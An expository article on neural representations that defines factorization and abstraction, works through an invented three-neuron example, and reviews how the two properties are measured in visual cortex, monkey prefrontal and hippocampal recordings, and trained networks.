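# Abstraction and factorization in neural representations: definitions, differences, and when one implies the other

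## Two properties of a code for two concepts

When an animal sees an object, or an artificial network receives a picture of one, the input produces a pattern of activity across many neurons or units, called a representation or code. The code for a red square usually carries both its shape and its colour, often in the same neurons. Such a code can have two properties, factorization and abstraction. In a factorized code, changes in shape and changes in colour move activity in perpendicular directions. In a code that is abstract with respect to shape, a change of shape moves activity in the same direction whatever the colour. Both properties affect how easily a simple readout can recover one concept while the other varies, and researchers now measure both in visual cortex and in trained networks.

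A code can have both properties, one of them, or neither. The literature also contains a claim that full factorization implies abstraction. Judging that claim takes a little geometry, because it depends on which directions are perpendicular to each other.

### Activity as geometry

The activity of a thousand neurons is a vector of a thousand numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Chung and Abbott (2021) call this space the neural state space in *Neural population geometry*, their review of work that takes this approach. Neurons are noisy, so showing the same picture repeatedly gives a cloud of points. The centre of the cloud is the mean response to that picture, and the two properties concern mean responses.

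The smallest experiment that can show either property uses two shapes and two colours, which gives four mean responses. Here are invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for a population of three neurons:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Blue square | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Red circle | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Blue circle | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Neuron 1's firing rate depends only on whether the picture shows a square or a circle, and neuron 2's depends only on whether it is red or blue. Neuron 3 fires more for red squares and blue circles than for blue squares and red circles, so its rate indicates which of these two pairs the picture belongs to, but not its shape or colour.

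Suppose the concept is shape. Colour is then the context, the property that may vary while shape changes. Subtracting the activity for the red circle from the activity for the red square gives (4, 0, 2), the change in activity when the shape changes and the colour stays red. This difference is a counterfactual concept vector. The same subtraction for the blue pictures gives (4, 0, −2). The two vectors have the same length but point in somewhat different directions.

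The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means perpendicular, or orthogonal, directions. The two shape vectors have a dot product of 16 − 4 = 12 and each has length √20, so their cosine is 12/20 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

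Orthogonality matters because a linear readout depends only on the component of activity along one direction. The readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form a vector that defines this direction, so a change in activity orthogonal to it leaves the sum unchanged. If every change due to colour is orthogonal to the weights that read out shape, colour can vary without affecting the shape readout.

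A concept with many values, such as the pose of an object, moves activity along several directions. All the directions made by scaling and adding these form a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. The variance of a set of points is their average squared distance from their mean, which is 6 for the four responses above. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread orthogonal to it, and so on. In the example, the leading component lies along neuron 1 and accounts for 4 of the 6 units of variance, while neurons 2 and 3 account for 1 each. Chung and Abbott point out that PCA finds the flat space containing the data, and that this space can have many more dimensions than the curved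 surface on which the data lie.

### Splitting the four responses into parts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the same two-by-two design for a theory of how abstraction develops while a network trains. Let *s* be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any four mean responses then have exactly one expansion of the form

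$$r(s,c) = m + s\,a + c\,b + s\,c\,k$$

where *m*, *a*, *b* and *k* are vectors with one entry per neuron. The vector *m* is the average of all four responses. The vector *a* is half the average difference between squares and circles, the part of the response that depends on shape alone, and *b* is the corresponding part for colour. What remains is *k*, the interaction term:

$$k = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[r(\text{red square}) + r(\text{blue circle}) - r(\text{red circle}) - r(\text{blue square})\right]$$

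The interaction *k* is the part of the response that depends on the combination of shape and colour, so adding an effect of shape to an effect of colour cannot predict it. For the invented neurons, *m* is (5, 5, 5), *a* is (2, 0, 0), *b* is (0, 1, 0) and *k* is (0, 0, 1), so only neuron 3 has an interaction.

The expansion replaces four vectors with four others and assumes nothing about the network or the brain. Yang and colleagues add the assumption that *m*, *a*, *b* and *k* are all orthogonal to one another to get exact solutions for training. Measured responses need not satisfy this restriction.

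The shape vectors follow by subtraction. With the colour held fixed, *m* and *c b* appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

$$\text{in red: } r(+1,+1) - r(-1,+1) = 2(a+k)$$

$$\text{in blue: } r(+1,-1) - r(-1,-1) = 2(a-k)$$

So *a* is the part of the shape vector that is the same in both colours, and *k* shifts that vector in opposite directions in red and blue. The colour vectors have the same form, 2(*b* + *k*) among squares and 2(*b* − *k*) among circles. Because the same interaction term *k* appears in both pairs of vectors, if colour changes the effect of shape, shape changes the effect of colour by exactly the same amount.

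The resulting turn can still differ greatly between the two concepts. In the example, *a* is twice as long as *k*, and the two shape vectors are 53 degrees apart. But *b* is only as long as *k*, and the two colour vectors, (0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, −2), are at right angles. The code in these three neurons is thus fairly abstract for shape but not abstract at all for colour. A statement that some layer or brain area "is abstract" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the concept.

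Yang and colleagues call the shape component "signal" and the interaction "noise", since only the interaction can lower the abstraction of shape in their model. The label "noise" could mislead, because the interaction is a systematic part of the response and averaging over more trials will not remove it. The interaction also carries information. It allows a threshold on neuron 3 to separate red squares and blue circles from the other two pictures, a grouping known as exclusive-or (XOR). If *k* were zero, no linear readout of the four means could make that separation.

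### The two properties in this notation, and the square

Perfect abstraction of shape means that *a* + *k* and *a* − *k* point in the same direction. The simplest case is *k* = 0, where both shape vectors equal 2*a*. It is also true when *k* is parallel to *a* and shorter than *a*. The effect of shape then has the same direction in both colours but is larger in one than in the other.

Factorization means that the changes due to shape are orthogonal to the changes due to colour. When *k* = 0, each concept has one direction, and the condition is that *a* is orthogonal to *b*. When *k* is not zero, there are two shape vectors and two colour vectors, so the definition depends on which of them are compared. A strict version, factorization in every context, requires both shape vectors to be orthogonal to both colour vectors. A looser version averages the responses over shape before finding the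 colour direction. Averaging cancels *a* and *k* and leaves *b* as the only colour direction, so the shape vectors only have to be orthogonal to *b*. Whether factorization implies abstraction depends on which version is used.

A code with *k* = 0, with *a* orthogonal to *b* and with *a* and *b* equally long has both properties, and its four mean responses lie at the corners of a square:

```
 red circle  •-------------------•  red square
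             |                   |
             |                   |
             |                   |   2b (colour)
             |                   |
blue circle  •-------------------•  blue square
                  2a (shape)
```

The top and bottom edges are the shape vectors in red and in blue. They are parallel, so shape is abstract. The two sides are also parallel, so colour is abstract too. Adjacent edges meet at right angles, which is factorization. If *a* and *b* differ in length, the square becomes a rectangle and both properties still hold. An interaction at right angles to the page would raise the red square and the blue circle and lower the other two corners, like a twisted sheet of card. Tilting *b* towards *a*, with *k* still zero, gives a parallelogram. Its opposite edges are still parallel, but its corners are no longer right angles.

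None of this requires each neuron to respond to only one concept. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses the square to illustrate a code with two abstract variables, and notes that rotating it in the space of firing rates doesn't change how a linear decoder generalizes. Before the rotation, one neuron might respond to shape and another to colour. Afterwards, both respond to a mixture of the two, but all lengths and angles are unchanged.

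A third property, invariance, is easy to confuse with the other two. A code is invariant to colour if changing the colour does not change the response, so *b* and *k* are both zero and the four points collapse into two. Shape is then perfectly abstract, and colour cannot affect a shape readout, but the code no longer contains any information about colour.

### Where the two words come from

The term "factorization" comes from research on vision and on disentangled representations. The ventral visual stream is the chain of areas in the primate brain that supports object recognition, and its later stages include V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Chung and Abbott describe a long-standing hypothesis that the stream "untangles" its inputs so that a flat boundary can separate one kind of object from another. One way to do that would be to discard everything except the object's identity.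 Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, argue that visual cortex also keeps information about pose and background, and places it along dimensions orthogonal to those that carry identity. They relate their term to disentanglement, which in machine learning often means recovering the independent factors that generated the data. Their requirement is looser than the strictest form of disentanglement because each factor needs its own subspace rather than its own neuron. They also stress that their measure does not constrain the layout inside a concept's subspace, where the changes may or may not be parallel.

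The term "abstraction" comes from the neuroscience of generalization. Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to four familiar images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses switched for all four images without a cue. Once the monkeys had met the new rules on one or more images, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under those rules, so they were inferring the change rather than relearning each image separately. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two regions of prefrontal cortex. They called the neural representation of the current rule set abstract if a linear decoder trained to identify the rule set in some task conditions could also identify it in conditions left out of its training.

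This is a stronger requirement than decodability. In the second after an image appeared, a decoder trained on all conditions could read the rule set from dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, while a decoder that had to generalize to new conditions performed at chance, because the direction that encoded the rule set changed from condition to condition. Bernardi and colleagues connect the geometry that does generalize to word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent words, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman". In this example, gender is the concept and royalty is the context. Yang and colleagues start from the same example and define abstraction as the alignment of such difference vectors.

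Lindsey and Issa connect factorization to abstraction in their discussion. They summarize the abstraction literature as concerned with variables that one can decode consistently regardless of the values of other variables, and then write that "a fully factorized representation should be highly abstract". Yang and colleagues repeat this claim in nearly the same words in an appendix on recordings from macaque visual cortex, just after cautioning that factorization and abstraction measure different things. They cite Lindsey and Issa for the claim, so the repetition adds no independent support, and neither paper gives a proof. It is also unclear whether "fully" covers every context or only an average over contexts. The claim is in tension with Lindsey and Issa's own remark that their measure does not require parallelism, because an abstract code has parallel concept vectors. Neither paper claims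 the converse, that an abstract code must be factorized.

### Other meanings of the same words

Part of the difficulty is that "factorized" has a second common meaning. Bernardi and colleagues call a representation "perfectly factorized" when each neuron responds to a single variable or to a weighted sum of several. Such a code is additive, with *k* = 0. In this sense of "factorized", the disputed sentence follows immediately, because both shape vectors equal 2*a*.

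The difference also affects how one reads results. Bernardi and colleagues compared their recordings with artificial data in which the eight task conditions sat at the corners of a box. They tuned the box's side lengths to reproduce the measured generalization. For both datasets, they scored how well a linear decoder could split the eight conditions into two groups of four, averaged over all 35 possible splits. In every brain area, the recorded neurons scored higher than all 100 simulated boxes, so they concluded that the data were inconsistent with a factorized geometry. This is evidence for interaction terms, but it does not contradict a finding of factorization in Lindsey and Issa's sense, which concerns the angle between subspaces.

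Other papers define these terms differently. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), an abstract code represents each factor linearly and approximately orthogonally to the others, while a disentangled code must be orthogonal but need not be linear. By that definition, a strongly slanted parallelogram is not abstract, although its shape vectors are exactly parallel. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) stays closer to Lindsey and Issa and uses "factored" only for codes with a separate orthogonal subspace for each conditionally independent factor of the process that generated the data. "Disentangled" is the least reliable of these words because it can mean one concept per unit or one concept per subspace. Bernardi and colleagues add that "untangled", the term from the vision literature, has yet another meaning.

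"Abstraction" also has unrelated uses. In reinforcement learning, state abstraction hides or removes details of the environment that are irrelevant to reward, whereas a neural code can be abstract about shape and still represent colour in full. In interpretability research, causal abstraction relates a simple causal model to the detailed workings of a network. Intervening on a variable in the simple model should have the same effect as the matching intervention inside the network. Parallel shape vectors do not establish this relation, because a layer can contain them even if no later layer uses them.

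## Measuring factorization

Measuring how well a code separates two concepts requires a definition of separation. At least three are in use, and codes with mixed neurons, slanted axes or an interaction term count as separated under some definitions but not others.

### Three definitions of separation

In the strictest definition, each concept has its own units, which is often what machine-learning researchers mean when they call a code disentangled. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, observe that the usual measures assume known generative factors, each of which ideally corresponds to a single dimension. For example, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train regressors to predict each factor from the units and score how far the match is from ideal. Kim and Mnih (2018) hold one factor fixed, vary the others, and check whether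 the unit that varies least identifies the fixed factor. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) sorts such metrics into families and compares them experimentally.

Higgins and colleagues (2018) define disentanglement using transformations, such as rotating an object or moving it sideways. These form a mathematical group, meaning they can be combined and undone. A code is disentangled if its space splits into independent subspaces, one for each kind of transformation, and each kind changes activity only in its own subspace. A subspace can have many dimensions and need not line up with individual units. The definition rules out an interaction term (*k* is zero), because if changing colour leaves the shape part of the code untouched and changing shape leaves the colour part untouched, the response is a shape vector plus a colour vector. The subspaces don't have to meet at right angles, so the responses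 can form a slanted parallelogram.

Lindsey and Issa's definition adds the right angles and drops both the private units and the group of transformations.

| Definition | Private units for each concept | Right angles | No interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per unit | required | follows, since the unit axes are perpendicular | follows |
| Independent subspaces under transformations | not required | not required | follows |
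| Orthogonal subspaces | not required | required | depends on whether one averages first |

Rotating a code doesn't change what a linear readout can do, so giving each factor private units makes little difference to such a readout. *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) reports that its own orthogonality score correlates more strongly with performance on downstream tasks than disentanglement does. This supports measuring angles between subspaces, at least when the goal is to find out what a later stage could read out.

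### The procedure, step by step

Lindsey and Issa built their test for artificial networks around 100 base scenes, each with an object in front of a natural background. They varied four parameters: object pose, background, lighting and camera viewpoint. The score for pose, at one layer of a network, takes six steps:

1. For each base scene, make 10 images that differ only in pose, and record the layer's response to each.
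2. Compute the variance of those 10 responses, summed over all units, and average it over the 100 scenes. This is the variance due to pose.
3. Average the 10 responses within each scene. The resulting 100 averages differ mostly because of everything other than pose.
4. Run PCA on the 100 averages and keep the leading components until they account for 90 percent of the variance. These components span the "other-parameter subspace".
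5. Project the responses from step 1 onto this subspace and compute their variance as in step 2.
6. Divide the variance from step 5 by the variance from step 2, and subtract the result from 1.

$$\text{factorization} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance due to pose inside the other-parameter subspace}}{\text{variance due to pose}}$$

The score is 1 if pose moves activity only outside the subspace, and 0 if pose moves activity only within it. "Averaged factorization score" is a fitting name because of step 3.

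A parameter's name can be broader than the variation in the images. "Pose" in these images covers rotations of up to 90 degrees either way about three axes, shifts in position, and changes in size by a factor of up to 1.6. "Camera viewpoint" is a random crop covering 20 to 100 percent of the image, and "lighting" is a random change in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Lindsey and Issa took these settings from the standard image distortions for training self-supervised networks, including the SimCLR and MoCo models in their own test set. Those models were therefore trained on changes similar to two of the four parameters.

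The procedure also works on the three invented neurons of the previous section. The responses to the red square and red circle are (7, 6, 6) and (3, 6, 4), which have a total variance of 5. The variance within blue is also 5. Averaging over shape gives (5, 6, 5) for red and (5, 4, 5) for blue. These differ only in neuron 2, so the colour subspace is neuron 2's axis. Shape never changes neuron 2, so the score for shape is 1 − 0/5 = 1. The same steps give a score of 1 for colour. Neuron 3's interaction lowers neither score because the averaging removes it.

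Natural films have no parameters to control, so Lindsey and Issa treated the difference between frames 200 milliseconds apart as the effect of motion and compared it with the variance across all frames. In one film collection the observer mostly stays still, so they attributed the short-term change to moving objects. In the other the observer walks through a city, so they attributed it to the moving viewpoint. This method avoids artificial images, but it also counts any other change within 200 milliseconds as motion.

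### Two axes and the angle between them

The arithmetic is simplest when each concept has one axis and there is no interaction. Let θ be the angle between the shape axis *a* and the colour axis *b*. Projecting *a* onto *b* leaves a vector of length |*a*| cos θ. Variance goes with the square of length, so a share cos²θ of the variance due to shape lies along the colour axis, and

$$\text{factorization} = 1 - \cos^2\theta$$

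| Angle between the axes | Score |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1 |
| 80° | 0.97 |
| 60° | 0.75 |
| 45° | 0.5 |
| 30° | 0.25 |
| 0° | 0 |

The score falls slowly near 90 degrees, so even 0.97 leaves the axes 10 degrees short of perpendicular.

The score, 1 − cos²θ, is also the fraction of the variance due to shape that a shape readout can use if it ignores colour completely. Such a readout can use only the part of *a* at right angles to *b*. At 60 degrees, that part carries three quarters of the variance. The score does not depend on the lengths of *a* and *b*, so a weak concept can score as high as a strong one.

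### The covariance-based score, and the order of averaging

The 90 percent cut-off in step 4 is a free choice. After a reviewer objected to choosing the number of components arbitrarily, Lindsey and Issa added a second score that has no such setting. It compares two covariance matrices, tables that record how strongly each pair of units varies together. One matrix, *C*, describes the variation due to the parameter of interest and the other, *D*, the variation due to all other parameters:

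$$\text{factorization} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C^{\top} D)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(C^{\top} C)\,\mathrm{Tr}(D^{\top} D)}}$$

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Tr(*C*ᵀ*D*) is the sum of the products of matching entries in *C* and *D*, so the fraction is the cosine between the two matrices treated as vectors. For two single axes, the result is again 1 − cos²θ.

With more dimensions, the two scores can differ. Suppose shape moves activity along one line and colour spreads it evenly over a plane that contains this line. The PCA-based score for shape is then 0, because all the variance due to shape lies inside the colour subspace. The covariance-based score is 0.29, since it reaches 0 only when the covariance matrices are proportional. The PCA-based score is simpler to interpret, as it measures how much of a concept's variance lies outside the other concept's subspace. Computing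 it also yields that subspace, which one can reuse for other analyses. The covariance-based score is easier to compute, and it weights each direction by its variance instead of either keeping or discarding the direction. Lindsey and Issa's main results were similar with either score.

For the covariance-based score, they obtain both matrices by varying the parameters "in the same fashion as above", which could mean two things for *D*. One could compute a covariance matrix at each value of the parameter of interest, varying only the other parameters, and then average the matrices. Or one could first average the responses over the parameter of interest, as in step 3, and take the covariance of the averages. The two procedures agree only when the interaction *k* is zero. For two shapes and two colours, *C* is *aa*ᵀ + *kk*ᵀ. Taking covariances first makes *D* equal to *bb*ᵀ + *kk*ᵀ, while averaging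 responses first leaves only *bb*ᵀ. For the three invented neurons, the score is 0.83 in the first case and 1 in the second. Anyone who reports this score should therefore give the order of operations.

No such ambiguity affects the PCA-based score, which in the same design reduces to

$$\text{factorization of shape} = 1 - \frac{(a\cdot b)^2 + (k\cdot b)^2}{|b|^2\,\left(|a|^2 + |k|^2\right)}$$

The whole interaction adds to the variance in the denominator, but only the part along *b* lowers the score, so an interaction perpendicular to *b* can raise it. For example, a shape axis at 60 degrees to the colour axis scores 0.75. Adding an interaction as long as *a* and perpendicular to *b* raises the score to 0.88, although the two axes are still 60 degrees apart.

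The reviewer had suggested a different remedy, measuring from every starting image the angle between the change that one parameter causes and the change that the other causes. Lindsey and Issa did not adopt it, but it comes closest to testing factorization in every context. For the three neurons, each shape vector, (4, 0, 2) or (4, 0, −2), has a cosine of plus or minus 0.32 with each colour vector, (0, 2, 2) or (0, 2, −2). Every pair therefore scores 1 − cos²θ = 0.9, whereas the averaged factorization score is 1.

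Speech researchers use a related measure that involves even more averaging. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced Cumulative Residual Variance in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. It measures how much of the variance of one concept's class centroids remains after projecting out the components of the other's, and a value of 1 means the two are orthogonal. In six speech models and two untrained baselines, the measure correlated with how accurately a linear classifier could identify speech sounds. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) also applies it to tones, and obtains each centroid by averaging all the responses in a class. If every combination of classes is equally common, this averaging removes the interaction from both sets of centroids,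 leaving only *a* and *b*. If some combinations are more common than others, the centroids of one concept include part of the other's effect, and an orthogonal code can look non-orthogonal. Varying one parameter at a time, as Lindsey and Issa did, avoids this mixing of effects.

### The invariance score

Lindsey and Issa score invariance separately:

$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance due to the parameter}}{\text{variance due to all parameters}}$$

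The total variance of the three neurons is 6. Shape accounts for 5 and colour for 2, which add up to more than 6 because each includes the interaction. Invariance to shape is therefore 1 − 5/6 = 0.17, and invariance to colour is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The caption of the paper's schematic figure describes a slightly different measure, which divides by the variance due to the *other* parameters. That version can fall below zero, whereas the equation's version stays between 0 and 1.

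This score requires no subspace or cut-off, and it ignores direction. It is also relative, so doubling the length of *b* raises invariance to shape from 0.17 to 0.44 even though the response to shape is unchanged. Two invariance scores are therefore comparable only if the same other parameters varied over the same ranges in both sets of images.

Factorization and invariance can rise together, but if a code is fully invariant to colour, its factorization score for colour is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. When the code is almost invariant, the score depends mostly on the small fluctuations that remain, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how much variance colour causes in the code.

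### What orthogonality buys with few examples

Lindsey and Issa used a simulation to show why orthogonal axes might help a readout. Each data point had ten binary features with values of +1 or −1, and each feature had its own axis in a ten-dimensional space. Eight axes were orthogonal to all the others. The angle between the last two, which encoded the target features, varied from 90 degrees to zero. They added Gaussian noise, drew a limited number of positive and negative examples for each target feature, and trained a linear support vector machine to read each one.

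With few training examples, accuracy fell as the angle between the two axes shrank, even though the features stayed linearly separable. This is probably because the simplest estimate of a classifier's weights is the average positive example minus the average negative one, which points roughly along the feature's own axis. If the axes are orthogonal, the other target feature doesn't affect the output of a classifier with these weights. Otherwise the weights have to tilt away from the other feature's axis, and learning how far takes enough examples in enough combinations of the features.

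The simulated code has no interaction term, so it is perfectly abstract at every angle tested. Accuracy therefore falls only because the angle is no longer a right angle.

This result has two limitations. The simulation assumed that noise was independent and equally strong in every direction, and a reviewer noted that researchers disagree about how well this describes the brain. The advantage also disappeared with many training examples. Lindsey and Issa attribute this to the simulation's simplicity and few dimensions, and suggest that the advantage could persist over a much larger range of sample sizes in a richer code. That is plausible, but the simulation didn't test it.

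### High scores that mean little

Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If a subspace covers *K* of *N* dimensions, a random direction has on average *K*/*N* of its squared length inside it, which gives a factorization score of 1 − *K*/*N*. If the subspace covers 10 of 100 dimensions, a code with no organisation would therefore score about 0.9. Lindsey and Issa acknowledge that factorization rises with dimensionality, other things being equal. A score of 0.9 has to be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence of factorized structure.

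The simple formula is a poor baseline for recordings because neural activity usually concentrates in a few dimensions, which makes chance overlap larger than the formula predicts. Researchers instead build the baseline from the data in one of two ways. Lindsey and Issa shuffled the object labels of the images in their macaque recordings and subtracted the resulting score; the scores for both visual areas stayed above zero. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* compares the measured overlap with that of 10,000 random subspaces drawn to match the covariance of the recorded activity. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* does the same with 1,000 subspaces. Its overlap measure, the alignment index, is similar to the PCA-based score, but it always keeps ten components and divides by the most variance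 that any ten dimensions could hold, whereas Lindsey and Issa divide by the total variance.

One network may also score higher than another just because its activity has more dimensions. A shuffle within each network tests whether its score beats chance. Showing that factorization explains some other difference between networks also requires testing whether dimensionality could explain it instead. Lindsey and Issa added that test at a reviewer's request.

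Noise can also raise the score. Suppose shape contributes 4 units of variance along an axis at 60 degrees to the colour axis, for a score of 0.75. If each of 100 neurons adds 0.04 units of independent trial-to-trial noise, the total variance rises to 8 units, but only 0.04 units of the noise lie along the colour axis. Computing the variance from single trials then gives a score of 1 − 1.04/8 = 0.87, although the mean responses haven't changed. Averaging over repeated trials before step 2 reduces the problem. Noise that remains in the averages of step 3 can instead lower the score by adding components to the other-parameter subspace. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* treats the two explanations of a small overlap, many dimensions and variable trials, as separate null hypotheses with a control for each. That seems the right standard for recorded neurons, but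 an artificial network that always gives the same response to the same image has no trial noise to control for.

### The cut-off and the choice of subspace

The cut-off matters most when a concept varies along a direction that carries little of the other parameters' variance. Suppose that, after averaging, 91 percent of the other parameters' variance lies along one neuron's axis and 9 percent along a second neuron's, and that shape drives only the second neuron. With a 90 percent cut-off, PCA keeps just the first axis and shape scores 1. With a 95 percent cut-off, it keeps both axes and shape scores 0. The covariance-based score is 0.90, because it includes the shared axis but gives it little weight.

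Raising the cut-off can only enlarge the subspace, so it cannot raise the score. Lindsey and Issa varied the cut-off from 50 to 99 percent, and their main results changed little. Those results are correlations across many networks, which depend on how the networks rank, so they don't show that any single network's score is stable. A paper that reports a single network's score should report it at several cut-offs.

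PCA on averages is only one way to find a concept's subspace. Naowarat and colleagues compared five estimators, using classifier accuracy instead of variance to measure disentanglement. They call a subspace disentangled from a second concept if a classifier cannot predict that concept from the subspace but can still predict it after the subspace is projected out. They estimated subspaces for gender (two classes) and profession (28 classes) in the language model BERT, using short biographies. Logistic regression and a concept-erasure method called LEACE each found a subspace from which gender could be fully predicted. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost no gender information, but a good deal remained after removing the logistic-regression subspace. BERT represented gender redundantly, so there was no unique gender subspace, and an angle measured from one choice of subspace may not hold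 for another.

The same experiment shows that separation need not be symmetric. The gender subspace, a single line, contained little information about profession, but gender was partly readable from the much larger profession subspace. A PCA-based score can be asymmetric in the same way, so computing it in both directions is worthwhile.

Low variance inside a subspace doesn't guarantee that a classifier will find no information there, so orthogonality in the variance-based sense is a weaker claim than the absence of information. Earlier studies of speech models found that the centroids of speech sounds and of speakers span nearly orthogonal subspaces. But when Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from centroids in the speech model HuBERT, a classifier could still read some information about the sounds from it. Removing that subspace did little harm to the recognition of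 the sounds.

None of these scores measures how a concept's changes are arranged inside its subspace. In the example with three invented neurons, colour has an averaged factorization score of 1 even though its two concept vectors are perpendicular.

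## Measuring abstraction

Detecting whether a concept's direction changes between contexts requires a different kind of measure. Bernardi and colleagues used two on their monkey recordings. The parallelism score compares the directions between mean responses across contexts. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear decoder on conditions left out of its training.

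### The parallelism score

With two shapes and two colours, the score for shape is the cosine between the shape vectors in red and in blue. Yang and colleagues call this cosine α. In the invented neurons, it is 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour.

Bernardi and colleagues defined each binary variable by splitting their eight conditions into two groups of four. They paired each condition in one group with a condition in the other, scaled the four difference vectors to length 1, and averaged the six cosines between them. Each split allows 24 such pairings, and they reported the one with the highest average because they did not want to assume in advance which pairing was right.

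Taking the maximum over pairings can change what the score measures. With four conditions there are two pairings. The matched pairing compares a square and a circle of the same colour, which gives the shape vectors 2(*a* + *k*) and 2(*a* − *k*). The crossed pairing compares the red square with the blue circle and the blue square with the red circle, which gives 2(*a* + *b*) and 2(*a* − *b*), so the colour effect *b* replaces the interaction *k*. Suppose *a* and *k* both have length 2, *b* has length 0.5, and all three are orthogonal. The matched cosine is 0, because colour turns the shape vector by 90 degrees, but the crossed cosine is 0.88, so the maximum is 0.88.

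Yang and colleagues always use the matched pairing. They describe α as equivalent to the parallelism score, which is true only if the matched pairing also gives the maximum. The formulas below use the matched pairing.

### What alpha depends on

Writing the cosine in terms of *a* and *k* gives

$$\alpha = \frac{(a+k)\cdot(a-k)}{|a+k|\,|a-k|} = \frac{|a|^2-|k|^2}{|a+k|\,|a-k|}$$

The denominator is positive, so α is negative exactly when *k* is longer than *a*. If *a* and *k* are orthogonal, both factors in the denominator equal the square root of |*a*|² + |*k*|². With *v* = |*k*|²/|*a*|², the ratio of the interaction's variance to that of shape, the formula becomes

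$$\alpha = \frac{1-v}{1+v}$$

For shape in the invented neurons, *v* is 1/4 and α is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. An α of 0.9 means the interaction has about 5 percent as much variance as shape.

The short formula fails when the shape vector is longer in one colour than in the other, since |*a* + *k*|² − |*a* − *k*|² = 4 *a*·*k*. Comparing the two lengths is therefore a quick way to check whether the formula applies. For given lengths of *a* and *k*, α is further from zero when the two vectors are not orthogonal. In the extreme case, where *k* is parallel to *a* and shorter, α is 1 no matter how close *v* is to 1.

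Alpha also depends on how the neurons are scaled. Bernardi and colleagues z-scored each neuron over single trials, subtracting its average spike count and dividing by its standard deviation. In the invented population, neuron 1 varies twice as much across the four pictures as neuron 3. Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation over the four means makes *a* and *k* equally long, and α for shape falls from 0.6 to 0. Z-scoring over single trials has a different effect because the standard deviation then includes noise. Either way, an α from z-scored data is not comparable with one from raw firing rates.

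### A score of 1 and the linear representation hypothesis

A perfect score does survive rescaling, because parallel vectors stay parallel under any invertible linear transformation. It also has a counterpart in the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes this precise using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or the French "roi" and "reine". In its definition for a model's output word vectors, a concept has a linear representation if, for every such pair, the difference between the two words' vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector. The paper uses the positive multiples, which form a cone, instead of the full line so that going from "king" to "queen" is distinguished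 from going from "woman" to "man".

Yang and colleagues prove that α = 1 exactly when both shape vectors lie in one positive cone. When α = −1, the two vectors lie on one line, but the change from circle to square in red has the same direction as the change from square to circle in blue. A probe trained on red pictures would then systematically mistake blue squares for blue circles.

The equivalence applies to the vectors used to compute α, which are usually class means. Park and colleagues' definition is stricter because it covers every individual pair, and individual pairs can differ in direction even when their averages align. They also show that training determines a language model's word vectors only up to an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation leaves an α of 1 between word vectors unchanged, but it can change an α of 0.6.

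### Cross-condition generalization

CCGP for shape is the average accuracy of two linear decoders that tell squares from circles. One is trained on red pictures and tested on blue ones, and the other is trained on blue and tested on red. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on new trials, but they come from the same conditions as the training trials, so it only shows whether the decoder is robust to noise.

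With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each side of a split and tested on the remaining two, averaging over all 16 possible test pairs. They note that training on more conditions usually improves generalization. CCGP values from experiments with different numbers of conditions are therefore hard to compare.

They had recorded only a few neurons at a time, so they built population responses by drawing each neuron's spike count from a separately chosen trial of the same condition. This preserves how noisy each neuron is but discards noise correlations between neurons. CCGP depends on the shape of the noise, so decoders applied to a real population could perform better or worse than the published numbers.

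### What the monkey recordings showed

Three binary variables describe the eight conditions of the task: the context (which of the two rule sets was in force), the value (whether a correct response earned juice) and the action (release or hold). The recordings covered 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in anterior cingulate cortex. Bernardi and colleagues analysed two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended before neurons could respond to the new image, so the analysis of that window used the previous trial's variables. The second began 100 milliseconds after the image appeared.

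| Variable | CCGP above chance before the image | CCGP above chance after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Context | all three areas | hippocampus; only very weakly in anterior cingulate |
| Value | all three areas | all three areas |
| Action | the two prefrontal areas | all three areas |

Ordinary decoding would not have revealed most of this pattern, because nearly all 35 ways of splitting the conditions were decodable in every area and both windows. For example, action was decodable in the hippocampus before the image, but neither its CCGP nor its parallelism score was above chance. Context was about as decodable in anterior cingulate before the image as in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after it, but it generalized only in anterior cingulate, where its CCGP was about 80 percent.

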